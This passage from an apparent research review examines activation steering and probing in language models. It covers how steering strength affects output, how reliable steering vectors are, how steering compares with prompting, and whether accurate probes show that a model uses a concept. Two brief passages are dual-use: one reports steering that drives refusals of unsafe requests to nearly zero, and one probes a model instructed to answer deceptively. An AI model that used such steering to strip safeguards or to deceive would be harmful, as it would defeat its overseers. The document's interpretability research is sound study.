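Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived what should happen as α grows, then tested the predictions on eleven language models. Their proofs cover a simplified setting in which concepts are non-overlapping sets of tokens, the model has learned its training data perfectly, and the steering vector is a difference of means. The effect of increasing α depends on what one measures.

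As steering strength increases, the probability of most individual tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than related ones, which leaves a useful range of strengths where related tokens are still becoming more likely and unrelated ones are becoming less likely. A few tokens keep rising and eventually crowd out all the others.

As steering strength increases, the average probability of the target concept's tokens rises along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, before levelling off.

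*General performance.* Near zero, the model's error in predicting ordinary text grows as

ΔCE(α) ≈ cα²

where c can't be negative because it is half of an average variance. Any steering therefore costs something. While α is small, doubling it roughly quadruples the cost.

For real transformers, they also proved that the output stops depending on the prompt as the steering strength α grows without limit. The toy model with two numbers per token shows why. With h = (0, 4) and v = (2, 0), a strength of 1.5 gives (3, 4), which rescales to (0.6, 0.8) at length 1. A strength of 20 gives (40, 4), which rescales to about (1.0, 0.1). The prompt's contribution was all in the second number, so almost none of it is left.

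Across models and concepts, the probabilities of single tokens rose and then fell as steering strength increased, and steering reduced general performance. To measure the concept as a whole, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept was present. The concept's presence usually followed an S-shaped curve as strength increased. The exceptions were settings where punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the text degenerated.

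Mitra cites this work as proof that the relationship between strength and effect "is genuinely non-monotonic across 11 language models". That is right for single tokens but overstates the result for the concept as a whole, where the effect mostly kept rising with strength until it levelled off. The failures Mitra saw on Gemma when the steering strength rose from 2.0 to 3.0 might be among the degenerate exceptions.

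Behavioural studies nevertheless find a peak, because a behaviour needs coherent text. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the share of unsafe requests that two Qwen3 models refused rose with strength, peaked at around 0.3 to 0.5 on that study's scale, and then fell to nearly zero. Refusals of safe requests also rose, reaching about 52% for the larger model on one dataset. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that stronger steering tends to put more of the concept into the text but, past some point, noticeably hurts fluency and instruction following. The combined score is therefore best at moderate strength. Steering too strongly in the negative direction also damages the output. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), Mistral 7B was usable at every strength tested between −2.5 and 2.5 but not at −6, while Qwen 2.5 and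 Phi-3.5 Mini stayed usable over a wider range.

The evidence contradicts the general rule that steering more strongly has more effect. The rule holds only in the lower part of the range of strengths. Several groups, using different models and methods, found that the effect peaks and then declines. The evidence grade is moderate, after a one-level reduction for indirectness because the models were small and other models did much of the scoring.

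This doesn't refute Mitra's procedure of doubling or halving from 1.0. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a similar search that first finds the largest strength before the text clearly degenerates, then looks below it for the strongest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit. Doubling can't skip a usable range whose top is at least twice its bottom. It can miss a narrower one, such as the range from 7 to 9 where Louapre saw the behaviour change, so the last steps need to be smaller. The procedure is supported within limits for mean-difference vectors at a single layer, but its grade is very low because none of these studies compares it with another way of searching.

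### Do larger models leave less room?

Some practitioners worry that the range of usable steering strengths, between too weak to matter and too strong for coherent output, shrinks as models grow. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues this from a small experiment on Google's Gemma 3 models. Its author had Claude build a vector from the words "owl" and "hawk" in one sentence, then ask what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). At each strength, the experiment recorded how often the answer contained "owl" and how many of five simple Python problems the model got wrong. The larger the model, the narrower the range of strengths at which it answered "owl" but could still write code. The largest models became incoherent before they said "owl".

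The experiment measures the right thing, but on an unusually hard task. Mitra already advises against steering facts, and a vector from a single pair is crude. The author thinks false facts may be especially difficult to steer toward and adds "I'm not very good at steering" as another possible reason for the poor results. In the comments, another practitioner reported testing a different steering method on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters and seeing no clear limit.

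*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) also found that steering changed behaviour less in larger models. It summarised the trend with an exponential curve, but the three model sizes it compared are too few to test a curve with three adjustable parameters. A smaller effect at a given strength also doesn't mean a narrower range of usable strengths, because the larger model may tolerate stronger steering.

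Other results go the opposite way. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, refusals of unsafe requests peaked higher in the 4-billion-parameter model (90% to 95%) than in the 1.7-billion one. Billa tested 23 concepts on five Pythia models and found that the number readable enough to steer grew from 5 at 160 million parameters to 9 at 6.9 billion. The average steering effect more than tripled between those two sizes, but nearly all of the gain came between 160 million and 410 million parameters, after which the effect dipped and recovered. Billa also cites Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that affect its behaviour.

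Golden Gate Claude is also hard to explain if the range shrinks. Anthropic reported using 5 to 10 times the feature's highest observed activation. The same multiple for Louapre's feature would be a coefficient of roughly 25 to 50, but the much smaller Llama model almost always produced gibberish above 20. Louapre couldn't explain the difference.

The claim that the usable range narrows in larger models gets a mixed verdict and a very low grade. Only the forum experiment measured the range itself, on one model family and three factual questions. Settling the question would require plotting both the behaviour and the loss of quality against steering strength for several sizes of one model family, using a behaviour known to steer well, such as refusal.

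## Does steering work as reliably as its users believe?

Steering can fail even with a good layer and strength. People who steer tend to expect that a vector that works on average will work on most inputs, and that a method shown to work on a few models will work on others. Some also believe that steering controls a model better than a good prompt does, and that it hardly matters how they compute the vector. Guides rarely state these beliefs as rules. They are easier to see in what people leave out of their tests, such as the variation across inputs, a second model or a comparison with a prompt.

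### Averages and single inputs

Early work on steering vectors mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual inputs instead. They steered two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a personality trait or an attitude. One dataset tests for short-sightedness by asking, for example, whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each question they computed

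m = score(matching answer) − score(other answer)

where the matching answer is the one that shows the behaviour, and the scores are the ones the model gives to the two answer tokens. They then steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how steeply m rose. On several datasets the slope was negative for almost half of the questions, so steering toward the behaviour pushed the model away from it.

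Braun repeated the test with the same Llama model on questions he hadn't used to build the vectors, 500 from each of his 36 datasets. At a strength of 1, steering pushed the model the wrong way on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. An earlier paper on the same experiments, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), reports an overall share of 29% to 43%, depending on the kind of prompt used to build the vector.

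Steering can move m the wrong way without changing which answer the model prefers. If m falls from 2.0 to 1.7, the probability of the matching answer (out of the two) falls only from 88% to 85%. Neither study's figure is a count of flipped answers.

Some of the unreliability also comes from the multiple-choice format. Tan and colleagues balanced the answer labels in their training data, but the models were still easier to steer toward some labels than others. Steering worked better on one dataset when the matching answer was B, and on another when it was A. This label bias explained a large part of the variation between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

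Results from written reasoning suggest that the problem isn't only the format. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, planted a hint toward a wrong answer in each question, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor, and steered the model to mention the hint in its reasoning. They counted the answers that began to mention it (n_conv) and those that stopped (n_regr), and reported the net change:

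Δ = (n_conv − n_regr) / n

With steering, many answers in several settings began to mention the hint, but nearly as many stopped mentioning it. Counting only the answers that began to mention it would make steering look successful in those settings. Steering worked best on Gemma-3 12B with general-knowledge questions, where the share of answers that mentioned the hint rose from 62% to 89%.

#### Predicting failure

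Braun found two measures that predict which datasets will steer badly. A practitioner can compute both from the contrast pairs before steering anything.

One is how closely the pairs' differences agree in direction, which also affects how many pairs a vector needs. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel in the average, so the steering vector is short. In two dimensions, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) each have a length of about 3.2 and average to (3, 0), which is nearly as long. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same length but average to (1, 0). Dividing the typical length of the differences by the length of their average gives about 1.05 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. In Braun's data, this ratio was near 2 for the datasets where steering worked best and above 4 for those where it worked worst.

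The other measure is how cleanly the two sides separate along the steering direction. Braun projected each activation onto the line through the two averages and computed

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each side's positions on the line. If the means are 2 apart, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a d′ of 4 and hardly any overlap, while a standard deviation of 2 gives a d′ of 1 and a lot of it. A higher d′ went with a larger steering effect and fewer questions moved the wrong way.

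These measures help decide whether a behaviour is worth steering, but they don't identify which inputs will fail. That also depends on the vector. When Braun built vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt, the vectors largely agreed on which datasets were easy to steer, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. They agreed much less on which questions were easy to steer, and some of those correlations were negative.

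Whether the belief holds depends on what "most inputs" means. Steering moved about two thirds of Braun's questions in the right direction, which is "most" only in the sense of more than half. If "most" means at least nine in ten, the evidence contradicts the belief, because steering fell short of that on most of the datasets. Even on the six datasets that steered best, Braun reports that 9.5% to 22.5% of questions moved in the wrong direction. The grade for this evidence is moderate, lowered one level for indirectness because the main results come from multiple-choice questions and older models.

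### From one model to another

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original papers had each tested only a few models, so the retest is a good test of whether such results carry over to other models, although none of the three methods builds a vector from contrast pairs.

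DoLa is meant to make answers more factual. It uses the logit lens to read token probabilities at an earlier layer, then favours tokens whose probability has grown most by the last layer:

score(x) = log( q_last(x) / q_early(x) )

Its developers had reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tried ten models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers, and used the best settings they found for each model. Accuracy at picking the single correct answer rose from 26% to 32% in the first Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B. It stayed the same in five models and fell by 2 to 5 points in the other three.

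DoLa is based on the assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer, which the researchers suspect is wrong. When they traced the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, both began to rise at the same layer, so comparing with an earlier layer did little to tell the answers apart.

Function vectors and task vectors are both meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt, such as "hot: cold, big: small", which show a model that it should give opposites. To make a function vector, researchers find the attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that matter most for such tasks and sum their average outputs. They then add this vector to the activations for a prompt without examples. A task vector is an activation copied from a prompt with examples. It replaces the activation at the same layer in a prompt without them.

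Da Silva and colleagues tried both on 11 tasks, including opposites, past tenses, capital cities and translation. For each combination of model and task, they compared the resulting accuracy with the model's accuracy when it saw five examples. The table gives the share of combinations that passed each level.

| Method | Half of five-example accuracy | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
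| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

The first two rows show that a setting copied from one model can fail in another. The original study found little benefit from using more than 10 attention heads in GPT-J. In Mistral-7B v0.3, the capital-city task didn't work until the vector included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half the model's heads. Someone who kept the GPT-J setting would have concluded that function vectors don't work in Mistral.

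They also found no clear link between whether the methods worked and the models' architecture, including the number of layers, the vocabulary size and the type of attention. So there is no known way to tell from a model's description whether one of these methods will work on it.

The results are more encouraging for vectors made from contrast pairs. Tan and colleagues found that datasets that steered well in Llama tended to steer well in Qwen too. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered the topic, sentiment and readability of summaries in 13 models from three families, with broadly consistent results. But Nguyen and colleagues got a reliable effect in only the largest of their three models.

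Moderate evidence contradicts the general belief that a steering method that worked on a few models will work on another. We lowered the evidence grade one level for indirectness because the broadest tests cover methods other than the one most practitioners use. For contrast-pair vectors alone, the verdict is mixed and the evidence grade is low because the tests cover few models or few behaviours.

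### Steering against prompting

*AxBench* is the largest direct comparison of steering and prompting in this literature that also scores text quality. It covers 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, taken from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features. For each concept, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 72 texts that contained it and collected 72 ordinary ones. With each steering method, they computed a direction at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B, then steered the models' answers to ten everyday instructions. For the prompting baseline, another model wrote a prompt to elicit the concept.

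A model then graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer graded 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5 overall. A zero on any of the three grades makes the overall score zero, as happens when an answer repeats "bridge" forty times.

| Method | Mean score, 0 to 2 |
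|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering direction | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| LAT, a method based on principal components | 0.127 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.105 |

The researchers gave the steering methods an advantage by trying 14 strengths for every concept and keeping the best, while they tried the prompt only once. But steering was also at a disadvantage because the layers were fixed and many of the concepts came down to particular words, which a model can easily include when asked. The gap was much smaller for ReFT-r1 on the 2B model, where it scored 0.633 at the earlier layer and the prompt scored 0.698. On the 9B model, the prompt scored about 1.07 and ReFT-r1 at most 0.63.

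Prompting also did much better than simple steering in Louapre's Eiffel Tower experiment and in the 2026 comparison by Yang and colleagues, but in all three tests the task was to put a named concept into the text.

#### Where steering wins

Steering did better in the newer test on summaries. Braun and colleagues changed the tone, topic or difficulty of summaries of chats, news stories and scientific papers, and compared steering vectors with prompts that asked for the same change. In small models, steering usually had the stronger effect. For news summaries by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1 was −0.08 with a neutral prompt, 0.27 with a prompt asking for optimism, 0.20 at a steering strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. In larger models, the two methods were about equal.

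The stronger effect came with worse summaries in every model once the steering strength exceeded 2, whereas prompting barely changed their quality. Before the text became repetitive, the models began to make up facts that suited the requested tone, such as happy events that weren't in the article. That is a serious fault in a summary, and a reader who sees only the sentiment score would miss it.

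Combining steering with a matching prompt worked best. Gemma 12B then reached a sentiment of about ±0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5, whereas steering alone needed about 1.5. Quality still fell at high strengths, sometimes faster than with steering alone. Braun and colleagues chose their layers by "established heuristics" and didn't search for better ones, so they may have underestimated what steering can do.

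The summaries also support Vogel's narrower reason for steering, that a prompt is hard to make slightly stronger or weaker. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, sentiment rose steadily with steering strength, while the prompts offered only three settings: encourage, neutral and discourage.

#### Several preferences at once

People often ask a chatbot for several things in one prompt, such as a formal email with short sentences and no jargon. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested how well steering can meet several preferences at once, using vectors for 36 writing preferences in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The study had no prompting baseline, so it doesn't show whether steering or prompting works better.

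Single steering vectors worked well for some preferences and hardly at all for others. Step-by-step structure, formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the ten best in both Qwen and Llama, and rhyme and screenplay format were among the ten worst. Emojis worked only in Qwen. Many vectors also had a different effect on real emails and summaries than on the short questions Subbiah and colleagues had used for tuning. Second-person narration mostly disappeared, while tweet style got stronger.

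On a 100-point scale, the preferences showed 16 to 40 points less strongly with two vectors at once than with one. With four vectors, most ways of combining them produced no visible sign of the preferences.

One of those ways was Mitra's advice to inject the vectors at different layers. In Qwen, this gave an average preference score of 50 and a coherence score of 41. Scaling the vectors to equal length, averaging them and injecting the result at layer 20 raised preference to 56 and coherence to 76. In Llama, the averaged vector scored slightly lower on preference (49 against 53) but much higher on coherence (88 against 48). The comparison isn't quite fair, because each separate vector kept the strength that worked best when it was used alone, so their combined effect may have been stronger. Mitra cites earlier work that supports the advice, so the verdict is mixed, with a low grade.

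Published research contradicts the general claim that steering controls a model better than a good prompt. The evidence is graded moderate rather than high because it is indirect: most of the tests involve getting small or medium-sized models to produce a named concept. Research supports, within limits, the narrower claim that steering can shift a broad property like sentiment further than a prompt can in a small model. The evidence for that claim is graded low because it comes mainly from one study with automated measures.

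### Two ways to compute a direction

Vogel's library uses principal component analysis (PCA), while Mitra's guide averages the differences between the two sides of each contrast pair. PCA starts from the same differences, d₁ to dₙ, and picks the direction w, of length 1, that maximises their spread:

Σ (w · (dᵢ − c))²

In standard PCA, c is the average of the differences. Some versions leave it out, which amounts to setting c to zero.

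Suppose a toy model represents each sentence with two numbers, the first for mood and the second for length. In one of two contrast pairs, the happy sentence happens to be longer than the sad one, and in the other it is shorter. Subtracting the sad sentence's numbers from the happy one's gives (2, 3) and (2, −3). The length differences cancel in the average, (2, 0), which leaves only mood.

PCA with c = 0 compares the sums of squares instead. Mood contributes 2² + 2² = 8 and length contributes 3² + 3² = 18, so PCA gives (0, 1), the pure length direction. The two methods' directions are perpendicular, and steering with the PCA direction would change the sentences' length but not their mood.

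If the length differences shrink to 1 and −1, the sums become 8 and 2, and PCA gives (1, 0), the same direction as the average. Standard PCA would still give the wrong direction because it first subtracts the average. This removes the mood part, which is the same in both differences, and leaves only length.

PCA also can't distinguish the direction w from −w because both fit the data equally well, so the program needs another step to determine which one means "happy".

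The example suggests that Mitra's rule that the two sides of a pair should differ in exactly one property matters more with PCA than with averaging. Averaging cancels unwanted differences if they point in opposite directions across pairs, but PCA can return the largest of them instead of the intended property.

*AxBench* is the closest comparative test, and in it the difference of means scored 0.239, more than twice PCA's 0.105. But its version of PCA used only texts that contained the concept. LAT, which scored 0.127, applies PCA to differences between randomly paired texts, and in many of those pairs both texts contain the concept or both lack it. Vogel's recipe uses proper contrast pairs, which should give it a better signal than either method, so the result is only indirect evidence against PCA in repeng.

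Other choices made little difference. Nguyen and colleagues built vectors from the model's own answers, from template sentences, and by two kinds of numerical optimisation. When they steered Gemma-3 12B on the general-knowledge questions, all four methods raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 points. PCA was not one of the four. The vectors from Braun's seven prompt types also steered about equally well, even though the cosine similarity between some pairs was as low as 0.07.

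The belief that the method hardly matters therefore gets a mixed verdict and a low grade. Different sources of examples can give equally useful vectors, but in *AxBench*, steering directions computed from the same training texts scored anywhere from 0.026 to 0.543. Averaging is a safer default than PCA for someone with no other information to go on.

### Concepts that only seemed unsteerable

Much of this evidence is discouraging, but some of the failures may come from poor settings. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) report that changing how they extracted the vectors let them steer hundreds of concepts that had looked unsteerable.

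Their benchmark has 512 concepts in five classes: fears, love of particular places, personas, academic experts and moods. To build a vector for the fear of marriage, they asked the model for its thoughts on 400 short statements. Half of the prompts began with an instruction to play someone afraid of marriage. A learning algorithm then found a direction that distinguished the two halves.

People usually take the activations from the last token of the prompt or the one before it. In Llama-3.1-8B, every prompt ends with the same four tokens: a marker that opens the header of the model's turn, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. None of these tokens relates to marriage, so the choice looks unimportant. The table shows the share of concepts that Davarmanesh and colleagues could steer with activations from each marker.

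| Class | Opening marker | Closing marker | Token chosen at each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| Places | 76.7% | 20.0% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 36.3% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| All classes | 61.3% | 49.3% | 78.2% |

An earlier study on the same benchmark used the closing marker throughout. Moving two tokens back from the marker made most of the fears steerable, but steering worked less well for the moods.

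The last column comes from choosing the token separately for each layer. When a transformer updates a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention. Davarmanesh and colleagues chose whichever of the four tokens gave the most attention to the added instruction. They then labelled each prompt containing the instruction by how much attention the instruction drew, instead of treating all such prompts as equally good examples. This brought the success rate above 90%. They also used attention to choose the layers. The full method steered about 95% of the concepts in this model, compared with fewer than half for earlier methods.

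These percentages are shares of concepts, whereas Tan and colleagues and Braun reported the share of inputs that steering pushed the wrong way. Steering can still fail on some questions for a concept that counts as steerable, so the new method's results don't show that steering has become reliable across inputs. The vectors came from prompting the model to act out each concept, so the results cover only concepts it can already act out when asked. The evidence so far comes from the method's developers.

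The result does change how to read a claim that something "cannot be steered". A failed attempt shows only that one method, with one set of choices, didn't work. One working setting is enough to show that a concept is steerable, but to show that it isn't, every reasonable setting would have to fail, and nobody can try them all. With four tokens to choose from at each of 32 layers, there are 4³², or about 18 billion billion, combinations, even before counting different steering strengths.

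The usual safeguard is a positive control, which means first checking that the procedure works on something known to be steerable. That wouldn't have been enough here. A researcher who used the closing marker and checked it on moods would have seen 99% success, then wrongly concluded that nine out of ten fears couldn't be steered. The control has to be a concept of the same kind, and the researcher should vary at least the token and the layer before giving up.

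Judged this way, the negative findings differ in strength. Tan and colleagues checked every layer before settling on one, and Braun's seven prompt types included some that took activations from a different token, which didn't help. The evidence that averaged vectors steer some behaviours poorly in Llama-2-7B is therefore fairly solid, though another method might still succeed. Subbiah and colleagues tried two layers and tuned each vector on five questions at a time, so their failure with rhyme is closer to inconclusive. Nguyen and colleagues chose layers by how well a probe could read the property there, but the probe's accuracy turned out to be unrelated to the steering effect, so steering the smaller models might have worked at a different layer.

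Mitra's advice not to steer factual accuracy or complex reasoning is another verdict of this kind. DoLa's poor results are consistent with the part about accuracy, although DoLa doesn't use a steering vector. Following the advice is a sensible way to save time, but it is untested as a claim about what models can do until someone reports which tokens, layers, strengths and methods they tried.

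## Does a probe that finds a concept show that the model uses it?

A probe's accuracy on new data is evidence only that information about a concept is present in the model's activations. It does not show that the model computed that information instead of carrying it over from the input, or that later layers use it to produce the answer. Many practitioners nevertheless treat an accurate probe as proof that a model represents a concept and uses it. For example, they conclude that a model must keep track of truth because a probe can tell true statements from false ones.

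### Scoring well on arbitrary labels

Suppose a toy model represents "cat" as (1, 0, 0), "run" as (0, 1, 0) and "blue" as (0, 0, 1). Someone tosses a coin for each word and gets heads for "cat" and "blue" and tails for "run". A linear probe with weights (1, −1, 1) outputs 1 for "cat" and "blue" and −1 for "run", so it predicts every toss correctly. But the model contains no information about the tosses. Its activations identify the word, and the probe's weights store the result for each word.

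Testing a probe on new sentences doesn't reveal whether it has memorised a label for each word, because most of the words in those sentences also occurred in training. If 90% of them did, a perfect memoriser would get all of those right and half of the rest, scoring 95%.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this into a standard check. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which every word had one of the 45 tags at random. They called the difference between the two scores selectivity:

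selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's score on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo because it did almost as well on the random tags. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only a tenth of a point.

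The control task has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has a single fixed tag in the control task. The best probe for the control task is therefore a pure memoriser, which makes it an odd comparison for a task that depends on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.5% on them, which would make it the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative, measuring how briefly the labels can be described given the activations. The description gets longer if the probe has to memorise a long list of labels.

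Researchers still use control tasks, often adapted to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

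*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations really encode the property, but this does not show that the model uses it.

### Networks that never learned anything

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. They had made many statistical comparisons without correcting for how many they made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and proposes rerunning the whole analysis on networks with random weights as a test.

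One experiment used BERT, an older language model, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The researchers averaged the activations over each sentence, trained a linear probe at each layer to predict whether the review was positive, and repeated this on 100 randomised copies of BERT. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (100 + 1)

so a real effect can get as low as 1/101, or about 0.01. At every layer, the probe on the trained BERT easily beat guessing. At no layer did it differ significantly from the probes on random networks.

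A random network can do this because it scrambles its input without erasing it. A review with "dreadful" in it still produces different activations from one with "delightful", and the probe learns from the labels which is which. A probe can therefore beat chance very easily, even when the network has learned nothing about sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about it, since its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have confirmed that advantage.

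For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers lack the information, since much of it comes with the word itself. A third experiment separated the word's contribution from the layers' more cleanly. It tested how well the latitude and longitude of places could be predicted from their names in Pythia-160m, a small open model, and kept the trained starting vectors while randomising the layers. The starting vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The trained layers raised this slightly, while random layers reduced it to about 38%. The trained model was clearly ahead of the random ones by the last layers, but most of the location information was already in the starting vectors.

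Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. People often judge an SAE by whether another language model can describe its features in words. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three versions of each with random weights. They also ran a control that replaced every token with a new noise vector each time it appeared. Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 features from each SAE, then judged whether the tokens marked in a passage fitted the description.

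In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The trained version stood out in the smallest models. The number of different tokens that activated a feature separated the two versions more reliably. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in random models they responded to only one or a few. A feature that responds only to the word "bank" is easy to describe, so it gets a high score whether or not the network has learned anything.

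### Changing the activations

A causal test changes the part of the activations that a probe reads and checks whether the output changes to match. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this with birth years in Llama-2-7B. They gave the model 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and looked at which decade it predicted next. To test a direction v of length 1, they took one person's activation and replaced its component along v with the component from someone else:

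change = (v · a_source − v · a_base) v

If the first person was born in the 1920s and the second in the 1980s, swapping along the right direction should move the predicted digit from 2 toward 8.

They compared three ways of finding the direction v. Ordinary least squares fits the birth years as closely as possible. Ridge regression also fits them but penalises large weights. Distributed alignment search trains v on the swaps, regardless of how well v predicts the birth year.

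| Method | Error in reading the year | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge, best penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Always guessing the average year would score 1 in the first column, and leaving the activations unchanged would score 13.7 in the second. So changing the activations along the most accurate probe's direction had no effect.

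Overfitting explains some of this. On people left out of training, the least-squares probe's error rose to 0.38, while the ridge probe's stayed at 0.28. But in a toy transformer whose correct outputs are known exactly, the least-squares probe read the target about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe even on held-out data, and still had almost no effect on the output. Someone choosing between the two by held-out accuracy, the usual safeguard, would have chosen the wrong probe.

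The reason is in the formula for the weights. Along each independent direction in which the activations vary, the probe's weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance with the target, σ² is how much the activations vary in that direction, λ is the penalty and n the number of examples. With no penalty, a direction with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 gets a weight of 0.25. A very quiet direction with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 gets a weight of 10. The probe leans on a faint correlation that the model may never use. With λ/n = 1, the weights become 0.2 and 0.001.

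In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a less extreme case in Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively and used a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's whole direction from layer 20 flipped the model's answer between "True" and "False" on 18% of statements, so the direction does affect the answer. They then split the direction into SAE features. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe flipped 7% of answers, while removing random features flipped under 1%. Removing 16 features that ranked high for both alignment with the probe and estimated influence on the model's answer flipped 12%, and removing 54 such features flipped 27%.

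The features seem to push the model toward answering "True". In one run, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the flips don't show that the features control honesty.

#### Where causal tests mislead

An intervention can miss something the model uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two components, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either is on. Switching off A or B alone changes nothing, even though the output depends on them. Large networks have many such backups. In the Gemma experiment, the model may therefore have used truth even for the 82% of answers that didn't flip.

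An intervention can also produce an effect through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, if it pushes the activations to values that don't occur naturally. Emneby and colleagues reduced this risk by using only values that a real name had produced. Adding a steering vector at high strength doesn't restrict the activations in this way.

Published research contradicts the belief that a probe's high accuracy shows the model uses the concept. The evidence is graded moderate, down one level for indirectness, because the causal tests cover a toy model and two language models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. None of these studies estimates how often an accurate probe finds a concept the model doesn't use. The evidence better supports the weaker belief that accuracy shows the model *learned* the concept, if the probe also does better than probes of random networks and probes trained on a control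 task. Few practitioners' recipes include either comparison.

### One direction for detecting, another for steering

A more careful rule is that logistic regression makes the better detector, while the difference of means gives the better direction for intervention. The argument goes back to *The Geometry of Truth*, a 2024 paper by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark on how models represent true and false statements. It works like this in a toy model with two numbers per statement:

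1. A true statement has the activation (1, 0) and a false one (−1, 0). Formality, which has nothing to do with truth here, adds s × (1, 1), where s ranges from −3 to 3.
2. Averaging cancels s, so the difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly the change from false to true.
3. That direction is a poor detector. Reading off the first number gives 1 + s for true statements and −1 + s for false ones. A formal falsehood (s = 3) scores 2, while a neutral truth (s = 0) scores 1.
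4. The direction (1, −1) ignores formality, because (1, −1) · (1, 1) = 0. Every true statement scores 1 and every false one −1. Logistic regression finds this direction.
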